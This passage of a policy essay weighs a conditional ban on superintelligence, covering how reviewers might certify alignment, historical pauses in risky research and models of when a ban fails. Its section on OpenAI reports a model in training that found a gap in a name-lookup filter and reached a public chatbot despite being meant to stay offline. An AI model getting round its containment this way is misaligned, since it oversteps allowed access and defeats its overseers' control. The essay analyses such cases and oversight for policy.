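| 50% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.009% |

Even 99% is a poor standard for a decision that could kill everyone. Developers could also try again after a rejection, having fixed only the faults the reviewers found. If each unsound attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of passing, a hundred attempts would give a 39% chance that at least one passed.

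One remedy is to require several reviewers to approve the same solution, but shared mistakes weaken this safeguard just as they weaken a set of safety tests. Suppose 10% of unsound solutions contain a flaw that the whole field overlooks, so every reviewer approves them. On the other 90%, reviewers make mistakes independently, at a rate that keeps each reviewer's overall f at 20%.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Sound solutions that pass | Approvals that are sound, with independent mistakes | Approvals that are sound, with the shared blind spot |
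|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 81% | 69% | 45% |
| 3 | 73% | 91% | 44% |
| 4 | 66% | 98% | 42% |

If reviewers make independent mistakes, four are enough for more than 95% of the approved solutions to be sound, though they also reject about a third of the sound solutions. The sound share of approved solutions never reaches half if the reviewers have the same blind spot. The third and fourth reviewers then lower it slightly, because they reject more sound solutions but still miss the shared flaw.

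Adding a reviewer who might notice different things, such as a security engineer paid only for finding faults, would therefore be better than adding another alignment researcher with the same training. The same applies to institutions. If the US and Chinese governments both relied on the same few experts, approval from both would be little more reassuring than approval from one.

### How well people and models judge safety research

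There is little direct evidence on how accurate such reviewers would be. The closest is from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested how well AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, as judged by experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time for judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident. Some of the initial disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from real differences about whether a technique would work.

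The final test used only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the answer key on 77% of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from luck. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to say much about which model is better.

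These figures measure agreement, and the researchers might agree on the wrong answer. Choosing the more promising of two research proposals is also a different task from deciding whether a finished solution is safe. As an illustration, if a certifier judged both sound and unsound solutions correctly 77% of the time, and 10% of solutions were sound, only 27% of those it approved would be sound. At 60% accuracy, 14% would be sound, only slightly more than the 10% if it approved everything.

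Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, there was some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. If models share this bias, a whole panel of them could make the same mistake. They could still help by searching for errors for people to check, but they shouldn't vote on whether the conditions are met.

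### What an outside review of Anthropic could establish

A small version of this kind of certification already exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to block or redact it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

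Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

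This conclusion can help a company decide whether to keep using its present models, but it would be of little use in deciding whether to lift a ban. The limited capabilities of present models would no longer be reassuring once someone built a much stronger system. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models' capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as they get larger.

METR has since had much more access, for a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

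Outsiders can't fully check a judgement that the conditions are met. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

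A ban would make this problem worse. The details of a safe design for superintelligence might also help someone build an unsafe one, and MIRI's draft would forbid publishing some such research. The public and most scientists might therefore have to trust a small group that has access to the evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is a poor choice for this role. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many of the people involved. He also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors,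 but bank supervisors get their powers from the law.

The objection about authority is more serious than the one about friendships. METR has published findings that a captured reviewer would probably have softened. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. So a reviewer without formal power can still improve a company's arguments. But a certifier for superintelligence would also need its own budget, a legal right to see the evidence and the power to stop a project.

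### When the enhanced people are the certifiers

Enhanced people might be the only ones able to understand an alignment solution that other enhanced people had found. That would make them valuable reviewers but hard to supervise. Reviewers who had designed the solution would be judging their own work, perhaps after spending their whole careers on it, and they might also expect to run whatever they built.

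High intelligence would not guarantee good judgement either. Baig and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 performed near chance on their test, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks. People differ from language models, but the finding is a reason to test enhanced people's judgement directly instead of assuming it rises with IQ.

A separate group of enhanced reviewers would help less in a small programme, because many of them would know the designers or have grown up with them. At the earlier illustrative estimate of 50 people at the target level per million births, a million births would provide only 25 designers and 25 reviewers if the group were split evenly.

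Ordinary people could still make several checks, besides using hidden-flaw tests and computer-checked proofs:

- **Forecasts.** The forecasting test suggested earlier could use 200 predictions, each made with 99% confidence. If that confidence was justified, six or more independent predictions would fail less than 2% of the time, so six failures would be a strong sign of overconfidence.
- **Separate answers.** Two groups with no contact could answer the same questions about a design. Outsiders could see whether the answers conflicted even if they couldn't follow the reasoning.
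- **Paid opposition.** The separate group hired to look for mistakes would have to narrow any fatal objection to one step that ordinary experts could examine.
- **Conduct.** Auditors could find out who would profit from approval, whether dissenters could speak freely and whether the system under construction was the one the reviewers had approved.

These checks would catch carelessness and many kinds of dishonesty. They would be much less likely to catch an honest mistake that all the enhanced people shared, especially about a superintelligence whose behaviour nobody could observe in advance. The paid opposition might also fail to find a real flaw, or might persuade the judges that a sound design was flawed.

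One safer arrangement would let enhanced people reject a solution but never approve one alone. A warning from people who had hoped to build the system would be very credible, because it would go against their own interests. Their approval would count as evidence, but ordinary institutions would make the final decision and would still have to decide how far to trust what they couldn't understand.

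### Counting scientists and voters

The *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves both scientific consensus and public support undefined, so a treaty would have to specify how to measure them.

Someone would first have to decide which scientists to count. Suppose 80% of 9,000 general AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe to build, but only 20% of 600 alignment specialists agreed. A combined vote would show 76% support, even though most of the people who had studied the problem full-time were opposed. Counting only the specialists might bias the result toward opposition, since people who already fear AI are more likely to choose that career. Governments could require a large majority in each group.

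The wording of the survey question matters as much as the choice of experts. Suppose 80% of experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 20% put it at 30%. A yes-or-no vote might show a broad consensus that the technology was safe, even though the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was about 6%. A survey should therefore ask for probabilities and reasons, and publish the minority's objections as well as the overall result.

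Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the main risks and the most promising ways to reduce them. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, but thinks views will converge as the risks become clearer and experts discuss them. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, as it probably did among the TASTE researchers, but it can also spread mistakes, so it would be sensible to record each expert's opinion privately first. During a long ban, a consensus might also form only because the doubters had retired or moved to other fields.

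Public support is easier to measure, but only within one country. Finke notes that few data exist on attitudes to limiting AI outside places such as the United States and Britain. A worldwide vote would give India and China together more than a third of the votes if counted by population, and would give Iceland as much say as India if counted by country. A rule could require majorities in most countries and in each region, but many governments would refuse to hold a free vote or to accept the result.

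The ballot question would also need to tell voters both the benefits and the risks. "Should we build AI that could cure cancer?" and "Should we accept a 1% chance of human extinction?" could describe the same proposal and get opposite answers. Holding two votes a few years apart would make it harder for one advertising campaign or one accident to decide the outcome.

Scientists and voters might still disagree. The statement requires support from both, so opposition from either should keep the ban in place. Even if scientists considered superintelligence safe, voters could have good reasons not to want it, such as fear of losing their jobs or political power. Expertise in AI doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much risk other people should take.

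The opposite case, in which voters want the benefits but scientists still have doubts, is more dangerous because elected governments would be under pressure to appoint more optimistic scientists or lower the threshold for consensus. A treaty could make this harder by fixing the survey question, the rules for choosing experts and the required majorities at the start of the ban, before anyone knew which side these choices would help.

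## What happened under earlier bans that were meant to end

Governments, scientists and companies have paused risky or disputed activities while they waited for knowledge, rules or technology. Some pauses ended quickly, and others have lasted for decades. One is still in place even though scientists have finished the work it required. None had a fixed end date, unlike the ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing that professional bodies requested in 2025.

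### Seven months without recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists began putting it into bacteria, and some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven colleagues to discuss the problem. That July they published an open letter asking researchers to hold off until an international conference had assessed the hazards and there were procedures for containing them. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

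About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and others. They agreed on provisional safety rules that let most of the research resume. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)'s official 1976 guidelines to this meeting. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Biologists bred a suitable strain.

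The people who judged that recombinant DNA research could resume were largely scientists who wanted to do it. Some of them, or their employers, also stood to make money from it. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

The pause ended before anyone had measured the danger, when the scientists agreed on precautions that seemed strict enough to let them study it. NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The scientists could start with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms, see what happened and adjust, but developers of a first superintelligence might not have that chance.

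### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Most of it is harmless. The controversy began when two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so it could pass between mammals through the air. Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work in 2012 while officials wrote new safety guidelines. In the summer of 2014, accidents at federal laboratories renewed the concern, although none involved these experiments.

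On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and the government itself would declare the pause over. Officials expected to need about nine months, six for expert advice and a scientific conference and three to write the policy, but they took 38 months.

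NIH paid for studies in the meantime, including an ethical analysis and a large assessment of risks and benefits. The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft by members of the government's biosecurity advisory board, used both. The draft found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, but that some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risks.

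Gryphon Scientific produced the risk assessment. NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), by two of the company's staff, reports that so much data was missing that they could only say which experiments were riskier than others. They concluded that human error was the main source of danger. In their model, someone was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, a study of animal bites suffered by veterinary technicians, so they had to borrow most of their figures from aviation and nuclear power.

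The missing data would have been cheap to collect. Ritterson and Casagrande suggested spending $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute, on biosafety research and a national record of accidents and near misses. They already worried that the idea was losing momentum, because the White House's January 2017 guidance left it out.

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause anyway on 19 December, the day the health department issued its new framework for reviewing such projects. The government had promised a policy but had never promised to wait until anyone knew how likely an accident was. Ritterson and Casagrande say this gap left open what level of risk should count as acceptable.

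Officials reviewed only four projects under the new framework before it lapsed, according to *Research Reviews* from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. In 2018 they approved, with changes, two projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. They refused to fund the most dangerous parts of the other two.

### A second pause with a different result

The government's stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding again. The White House said the pause would last until there was a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy", as quoted in Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function"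 research* (2025).

The White House missed its deadline, the magazine Reason (2025) reported that September. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost fifteen months after the order, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

For the most dangerous experiments, the pause has become a funding ban with no stated end. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that such research should not happen "in any circumstance". Research that might prove dangerous can still be funded if an independent body finds that it is not the prohibited kind. But the 2025 suspension remains in force until federal agencies have issued detailed guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review system is in place. ASPR has said who will administer the independent body but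 has not yet published the details.

Each pause ended, or was meant to end, when the government adopted a policy, but the officials who wrote the second policy had become much less willing to accept the risk. An AI ban that ends when a regulator writes its rules, like the Sanders–Casar pause on advanced systems other than superintelligence, could likewise end with permission or a permanent prohibition, depending on who is in office.

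### California's wait for a nuclear waste site

In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until there was a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Before the ban can end, the state's energy commission has to find that a demonstrated disposal technology exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The legislature can then reject the finding. In 1978 the commission concluded that no such technology existed.

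Electricity companies challenged the law, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear plants for radiation safety, but the court accepted that California had acted for economic reasons. If the waste had nowhere to go, storing it could become very expensive and might force plants to close.

The research California was waiting for did get funding. A 1982 federal law charged nuclear plant operators a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a national disposal site, and the fund has grown to more than $40 billion. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it. In 2015 the nuclear regulator's staff finished their safety review anyway. They found that the design met the technical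 requirements, although the government lacked some of the land and water rights it needed.

California's restriction was still in force in 2025, almost fifty years after it began. Better engineering might not have ended it much sooner, because the remaining obstacle was largely that Nevada didn't want the waste. California could not have solved this even if it had wanted new reactors, because the law made the state depend on a federal decision. Finland has built a deep repository for its own waste, but that doesn't meet the law's requirement for US federal approval.

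### Whaling after the scientists had finished

The International Whaling Commission is a body of governments that sets limits on whale catches. By the 1970s it had allowed whalers to reduce several species to a small fraction of their original numbers, partly because its scientists couldn't agree on how many whales were left. In 1982 it voted to set all commercial limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision committed the members to keep the ban under review using the best scientific advice, assess its effects by 1990, and consider other limits.

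The commission's scientists spent years developing a safer way to set catch limits. Earlier methods had relied on facts about whale biology that nobody knew well. The new procedure needed only past catches and estimates of whale numbers. Several teams proposed rival versions, and the scientists tested them on simulated whale populations over 100 years. They fed the procedures bad data, such as population estimates that were far too high, to see whether the whales would survive. The version they chose allows no catch from a population estimated to be below 54% of its original size.

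This is close to what supporters of a conditional AI ban hope for. Scientists used the time the ban gave them to design a cautious procedure and test it against their own likely mistakes. But in 1993 the commission declined to adopt the procedure, and the chair of its scientific committee resigned in protest. The members accepted it in principle a year later, but refused to use it until they had agreed on a system of inspectors and observers. Negotiations over that system broke down in the 2000s.

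Some governments had good practical reasons to insist on inspection, since whalers had cheated before and the Soviet Union had hidden huge illegal catches. But many members had also come to believe that killing whales for profit was wrong however many whales there were, so no population model could resolve their objection. In 2018 the commission adopted a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. At the same meeting Japan proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling, and lost by 41 votes to 27. Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so Japan would have needed 51 of those 68.

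Norway formally objected to the International Whaling Commission's moratorium, so it was not bound by it, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The moratorium still holds for most of the world, but not for the countries that most wanted to hunt whales.

### Eleven days at OpenAI

In the most recent example, on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model was training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web because it was not supposed to reach the live internet. It found a gap in the filter on the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not get out.

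OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. It promised to wait until it had checked that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It resumed work on 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI thought about its rules as well as its network. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It treats full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation, as a goal.

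OpenAI announced more changes after work restarted. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported on 23 October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that its strongest models now continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

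OpenAI set the conditions, made the repairs and decided when it was ready. On 16 November, more than six weeks after the pause ended, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside.

The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most valuable work at short notice, but it was about as easy to end as a pause can be. The company was looking for a specific hole in its own network, its engineers knew how to close it, and nobody had to establish whether the model's goals were safe.

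### Treaties without a finishing line

Most proposals for a worldwide AI ban would need a treaty, so how earlier treaties end also matters. Finke examined the exit clauses of major arms-control and environmental agreements. None states criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been met. They mostly set out how a country can leave before then.

| Treaty | Stated duration | What has happened |
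|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice, and the treaty lapsed |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, later made indefinite | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody has left, but members accuse each other of violations |
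| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | None | Nobody has left |
| START, on nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years | Later agreements replaced it, and the last has expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | None | The United States left, rejoined and then gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Nobody has left, but no nuclear-armed country has joined |

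Setting a condition for ending the ban would make little sense for some of these treaties, since nobody expects scientists to discover a safe way to use plague as a weapon. A conditional AI ban is different because its supporters hope the reason for it will disappear. Its negotiators would have to write a clause that sets out when the ban ends, and Finke did not find one in any of these treaties.

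The closest model for writing conditions later is the agreement on the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to study the problem but accepted no binding cuts, which they agreed on two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order for AI, imposing restrictions first and setting the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer. That is sensible, but it weakens the precedent. Governments used new knowledge about ozone to justify tighter rules, whereas they would use new knowledge about AI to justify looser ones, and acting on a mistake would have very different consequences.

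START shows another way a waiting period can go wrong. The Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, collapsed within months of signing it. The remaining governments negotiated replacements, but Russia suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023. An AI ban that lasted as long as MIRI thinks might be necessary would have to survive political changes that large.

### What separated the waits that ended

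| Pause | What was missing | Who had to supply it | Who could end the pause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | An assessment of the hazards, and safety procedures | Biologists | Biologists | Ended after seven months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new policy | US government | US government | Ended after 38 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | A stricter policy and a review system | US government | US government | Funding ban for the most dangerous work; reviews of other work still pending |
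| Nuclear plants in California, 1976 | An approved way to dispose of waste | US government | California | Still in force in 2025 |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | A scientific assessment and new catch limits | Scientists and member governments | Three-quarters of voting governments | Still in force |
| OpenAI's top models, 2026 | A secure network and more testing | OpenAI | OpenAI | Ended after 11 days |

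In all three pauses that have ended, the people who could end the pause were also able to supply what was missing. That made the wait short, or at least finite, but it left them judging their own work. An independent certifier for AI would be safer because it would avoid this conflict, but the ban would probably last longer. Under MIRI's draft, researchers would have to produce the alignment science, and the United States and China would both have to accept it. The whaling commission has a similar division between scientists and governments, although no single country has a veto.

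Money helped get research done but didn't settle whether a pause would end. Gryphon's paid assessment informed the 2017 policy, but nobody paid for the accident data the assessment lacked. Nuclear operators paid tens of billions of dollars towards waste disposal without getting a site. Governments that fund alignment research during an AI ban therefore shouldn't expect this to produce agreement about what to do with the results.

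The longest waits became arguments about values. Governments that objected to whaling itself weren't persuaded by better whale counts, and Nevadans didn't want nuclear waste even if the repository design was sound. The same could easily happen with AI. People who support a ban because they fear extinction might change their minds if alignment were solved, but those who fear losing their jobs or their influence over the future would have little reason to. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also makes public support a condition for lifting the ban, so its signatories might regard a permanent ban as a legitimate result, whereas someone who wants a ban only to gain time for alignment research might see it as a failure.

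Negotiators could reduce this risk by stating at the start which objections the ban is meant to address. They could also require a vote within a fixed time after the certifier accepts the evidence. The whaling commission promised only to "consider" new limits, so it could keep that promise without setting any.

### How far the comparison goes

These six pauses are a small set, chosen because each had a stated aim and left good records. Pauses that people ignored or forgot are missing, and including them might change the pattern. Other explanations also fit these cases. All three pauses that ended concerned research, while the two that have lasted for decades concern industries. The pauses that ended also waited mainly for rules or repairs, which are easier to produce than a disposal site for waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. Some supporters of the whaling and nuclear restrictions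 probably wanted a permanent ban from the start, so not every long wait should be read as a sincere but failed search for knowledge.

An AI ban would also face much stronger commercial pressure than most of these pauses did. Few people outside a handful of countries wanted whale meat, and California could get electricity from other sources. Companies have committed trillions of dollars to AI. They would have a strong reason to produce whatever was required to end the ban, as the biologists did in 1975, but an equally strong reason to push for requirements that were easy to meet.

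International enforcement would be harder as well. The gain-of-function pauses covered only research funded by the US federal government, and OpenAI's pause covered only one company. The whaling moratorium is the only worldwide ban among the six. It has survived the departure of Japan, a major whaling country, because Japan's catches don't force other countries to start whaling. If a leading AI power left a ban, the remaining members might decide they had to resume development too.

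## How long the wait could be and when it stops paying

A ban could fail at any point before whatever people were waiting for was ready. Nobody knows how likely that is in a given year, but different failure rates have very different consequences. If the chance of failure is f every year, then over t years:

chance that the ban lasts = (1 − f)^t

| Length of wait | 1% yearly chance of failure | 2% | 4% |
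|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 20 years | 82% | 67% | 44% |
| 30 years | 74% | 55% | 29% |
| 40 years | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 60 years | 55% | 30% | 9% |

Emulation would take more than 20 years even on optimistic estimates, and the stronger genetic methods more than 30. Neither figure includes the alignment work that would follow. For a ban to have an 80% chance of lasting 40 years, its yearly chance of failure would have to stay below about 0.6%.

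A ban's yearly chance of failure probably wouldn't be constant. It might be highest at the start, before inspectors had found all the chips. If it were 5% for the first five years and 1% after that, the ban would have a 54% chance of lasting 40 years.

### When a failed ban is worse than no ban

Let S be the chance that the ban lasts, p1 the risk of catastrophe after a successful wait, and p2 the risk if the ban fails. Then:

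chance of a good outcome = S × (1 − p1) + (1 − S) × (1 − p2)

If p0 is the risk of building superintelligence now, the alternative is 1 − p0.

Suppose S is 55%, which is roughly a 30-year wait at a 2% yearly chance of failure. Suppose also that p0 is 20% and that a successful wait would cut the risk to 5%. If a failed ban leaves the risk at 20%, waiting gives an 88% chance of a good outcome, compared with 80% for building now. If a failed ban raises the risk to 40%, waiting gives 79%, slightly worse than not waiting. All these inputs are illustrative. The two options are equally good when:

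p2 = p0 + S × (p0 − p1) ÷ (1 − S)

That is about 38% here. The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous someone thinks it would be to build superintelligence now. If p0 were 5% and waiting cut it to 1%, waiting would be a mistake even if a failed ban raised the risk to only about 10%. For someone who puts p0 at 95%, a failed ban could add at most five percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that a ban that lasts will deliver what people were waiting for. If there were only a 50% chance of that, and the risk otherwise stayed at 20%, p1 would average 12.5% and the threshold for p2 would fall from 38% to 29%.

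A failed ban could leave people safer than no ban, since they would keep whatever they had learned about alignment. Whether p2 is above or below p0 depends largely on how much easier dangerous AI becomes to build in the meantime.

### Cheaper training and stored-up chips

If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the rate MIRI uses in its draft, it will fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. A system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would then take about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the number MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could train it in about 12 days.

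Estimates of the yearly rate vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about three from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but describes this method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls.

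| Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall over ten years at the same rate |
|---|---|
| 2 times | About 1,000-fold |
| 3 times | About 59,000-fold |
| 6 times | About 60 million-fold |
| 10 times | 10 billion-fold |
| 60 times | About 6 × 10¹⁷-fold |

The last two rows are hard to believe. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, one H100 could complete today's 10²⁷ FLOP run in under two minutes by 2036. These rates come from short periods of very rapid progress and are unlikely to last a decade. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates nearly tenfold, and that much of the gain may come from better data instead of better algorithms.

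A limit on computation might slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency improved 3,360-fold over roughly 11 years, and attributes 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help more as training runs get larger. The other changes improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. If researchers could achieve only that rate under a ban, ten years of work would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 2.4 rather than 59,000.

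That would make a long ban much easier to maintain, but this reading is optimistic. Once the ban failed, developers could scale up again and benefit from any new methods that only work in large runs. Single discoveries can also matter a lot, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold. But if the draft's restrictions on research worked, progress during the ban could be slower still.

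Chips could also accumulate. MIRI's draft keeps existing chips in monitored buildings, so a government that broke the agreement could start training on them almost at once. Scher and colleagues say that if countries instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose the more permissive version partly to preserve safe uses of AI.

Suppose a ban failed when developers had 100 times more computing power to train with and methods that were 100 times more efficient. Together these would be equivalent to a 10,000-fold increase in computation. Training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improved threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would normally take about 3.4 years, but after the ban developers might get most of it in their first large training run.

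### How little time a lapse might leave

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

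If a ban froze AI at today's level and then failed, and the same trend resumed, models would reach tasks that take a person a year (about 2,000 working hours) after 6.2 more doublings, or about 22 months. Chips and methods accumulated during the ban could shorten that time.

The trend is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but one plausible systematic error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift the 22-month figure by only about four months.

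A more serious objection is that work inside companies is messier than METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with internal company data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 41-fold gap equals about 19 months of doublings. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay could be much longer.

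Even a few years would be a short time to finish alignment research planned for several decades. Governments might restore the ban in that time. If they couldn't, p2 would probably be higher than the risk of building superintelligence with the same knowledge but no sudden jump in capability.

### What people lose while they wait

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that an aligned superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. At the current rate, nearly 1.9 billion people would die during a 30-year ban. The ban would not be to blame for all of these deaths, because new treatments would take time to reach people and a superintelligence might kill everyone instead. But a ban that prevented even a small share of possible cures would do enormous harm.

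Other catastrophes could happen during the wait, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that a superintelligence might have helped prevent. In the example where waiting gives an 88% chance of a good outcome, a 0.3% yearly chance of such a catastrophe would, over 30 years, cancel nearly all the advantage of waiting. That assumes superintelligence would remove these other dangers completely, which is a generous assumption in favor of building it now.

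Governments might abuse the powers they need to enforce a ban. Bostrom warns that a strong control apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people at a company could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. They suggest limiting the risk of abuse with narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency.

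This reply is more convincing for a short ban than a long one. If methods became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than one chip after three years to keep the same control over capabilities. Eventually they might have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Slowing research into better methods therefore makes the ban easier to enforce and protects people's privacy.

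A temporary ban might also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. The people deciding when to launch might usually be healthy and not very old, so they could always wait a few more decades. By then, another group in the same position might have replaced them.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom works out how long to wait if the only thing that matters is how long people alive today can expect to live. The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch would raise that to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch with risk x then increases life expectancy if:

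(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

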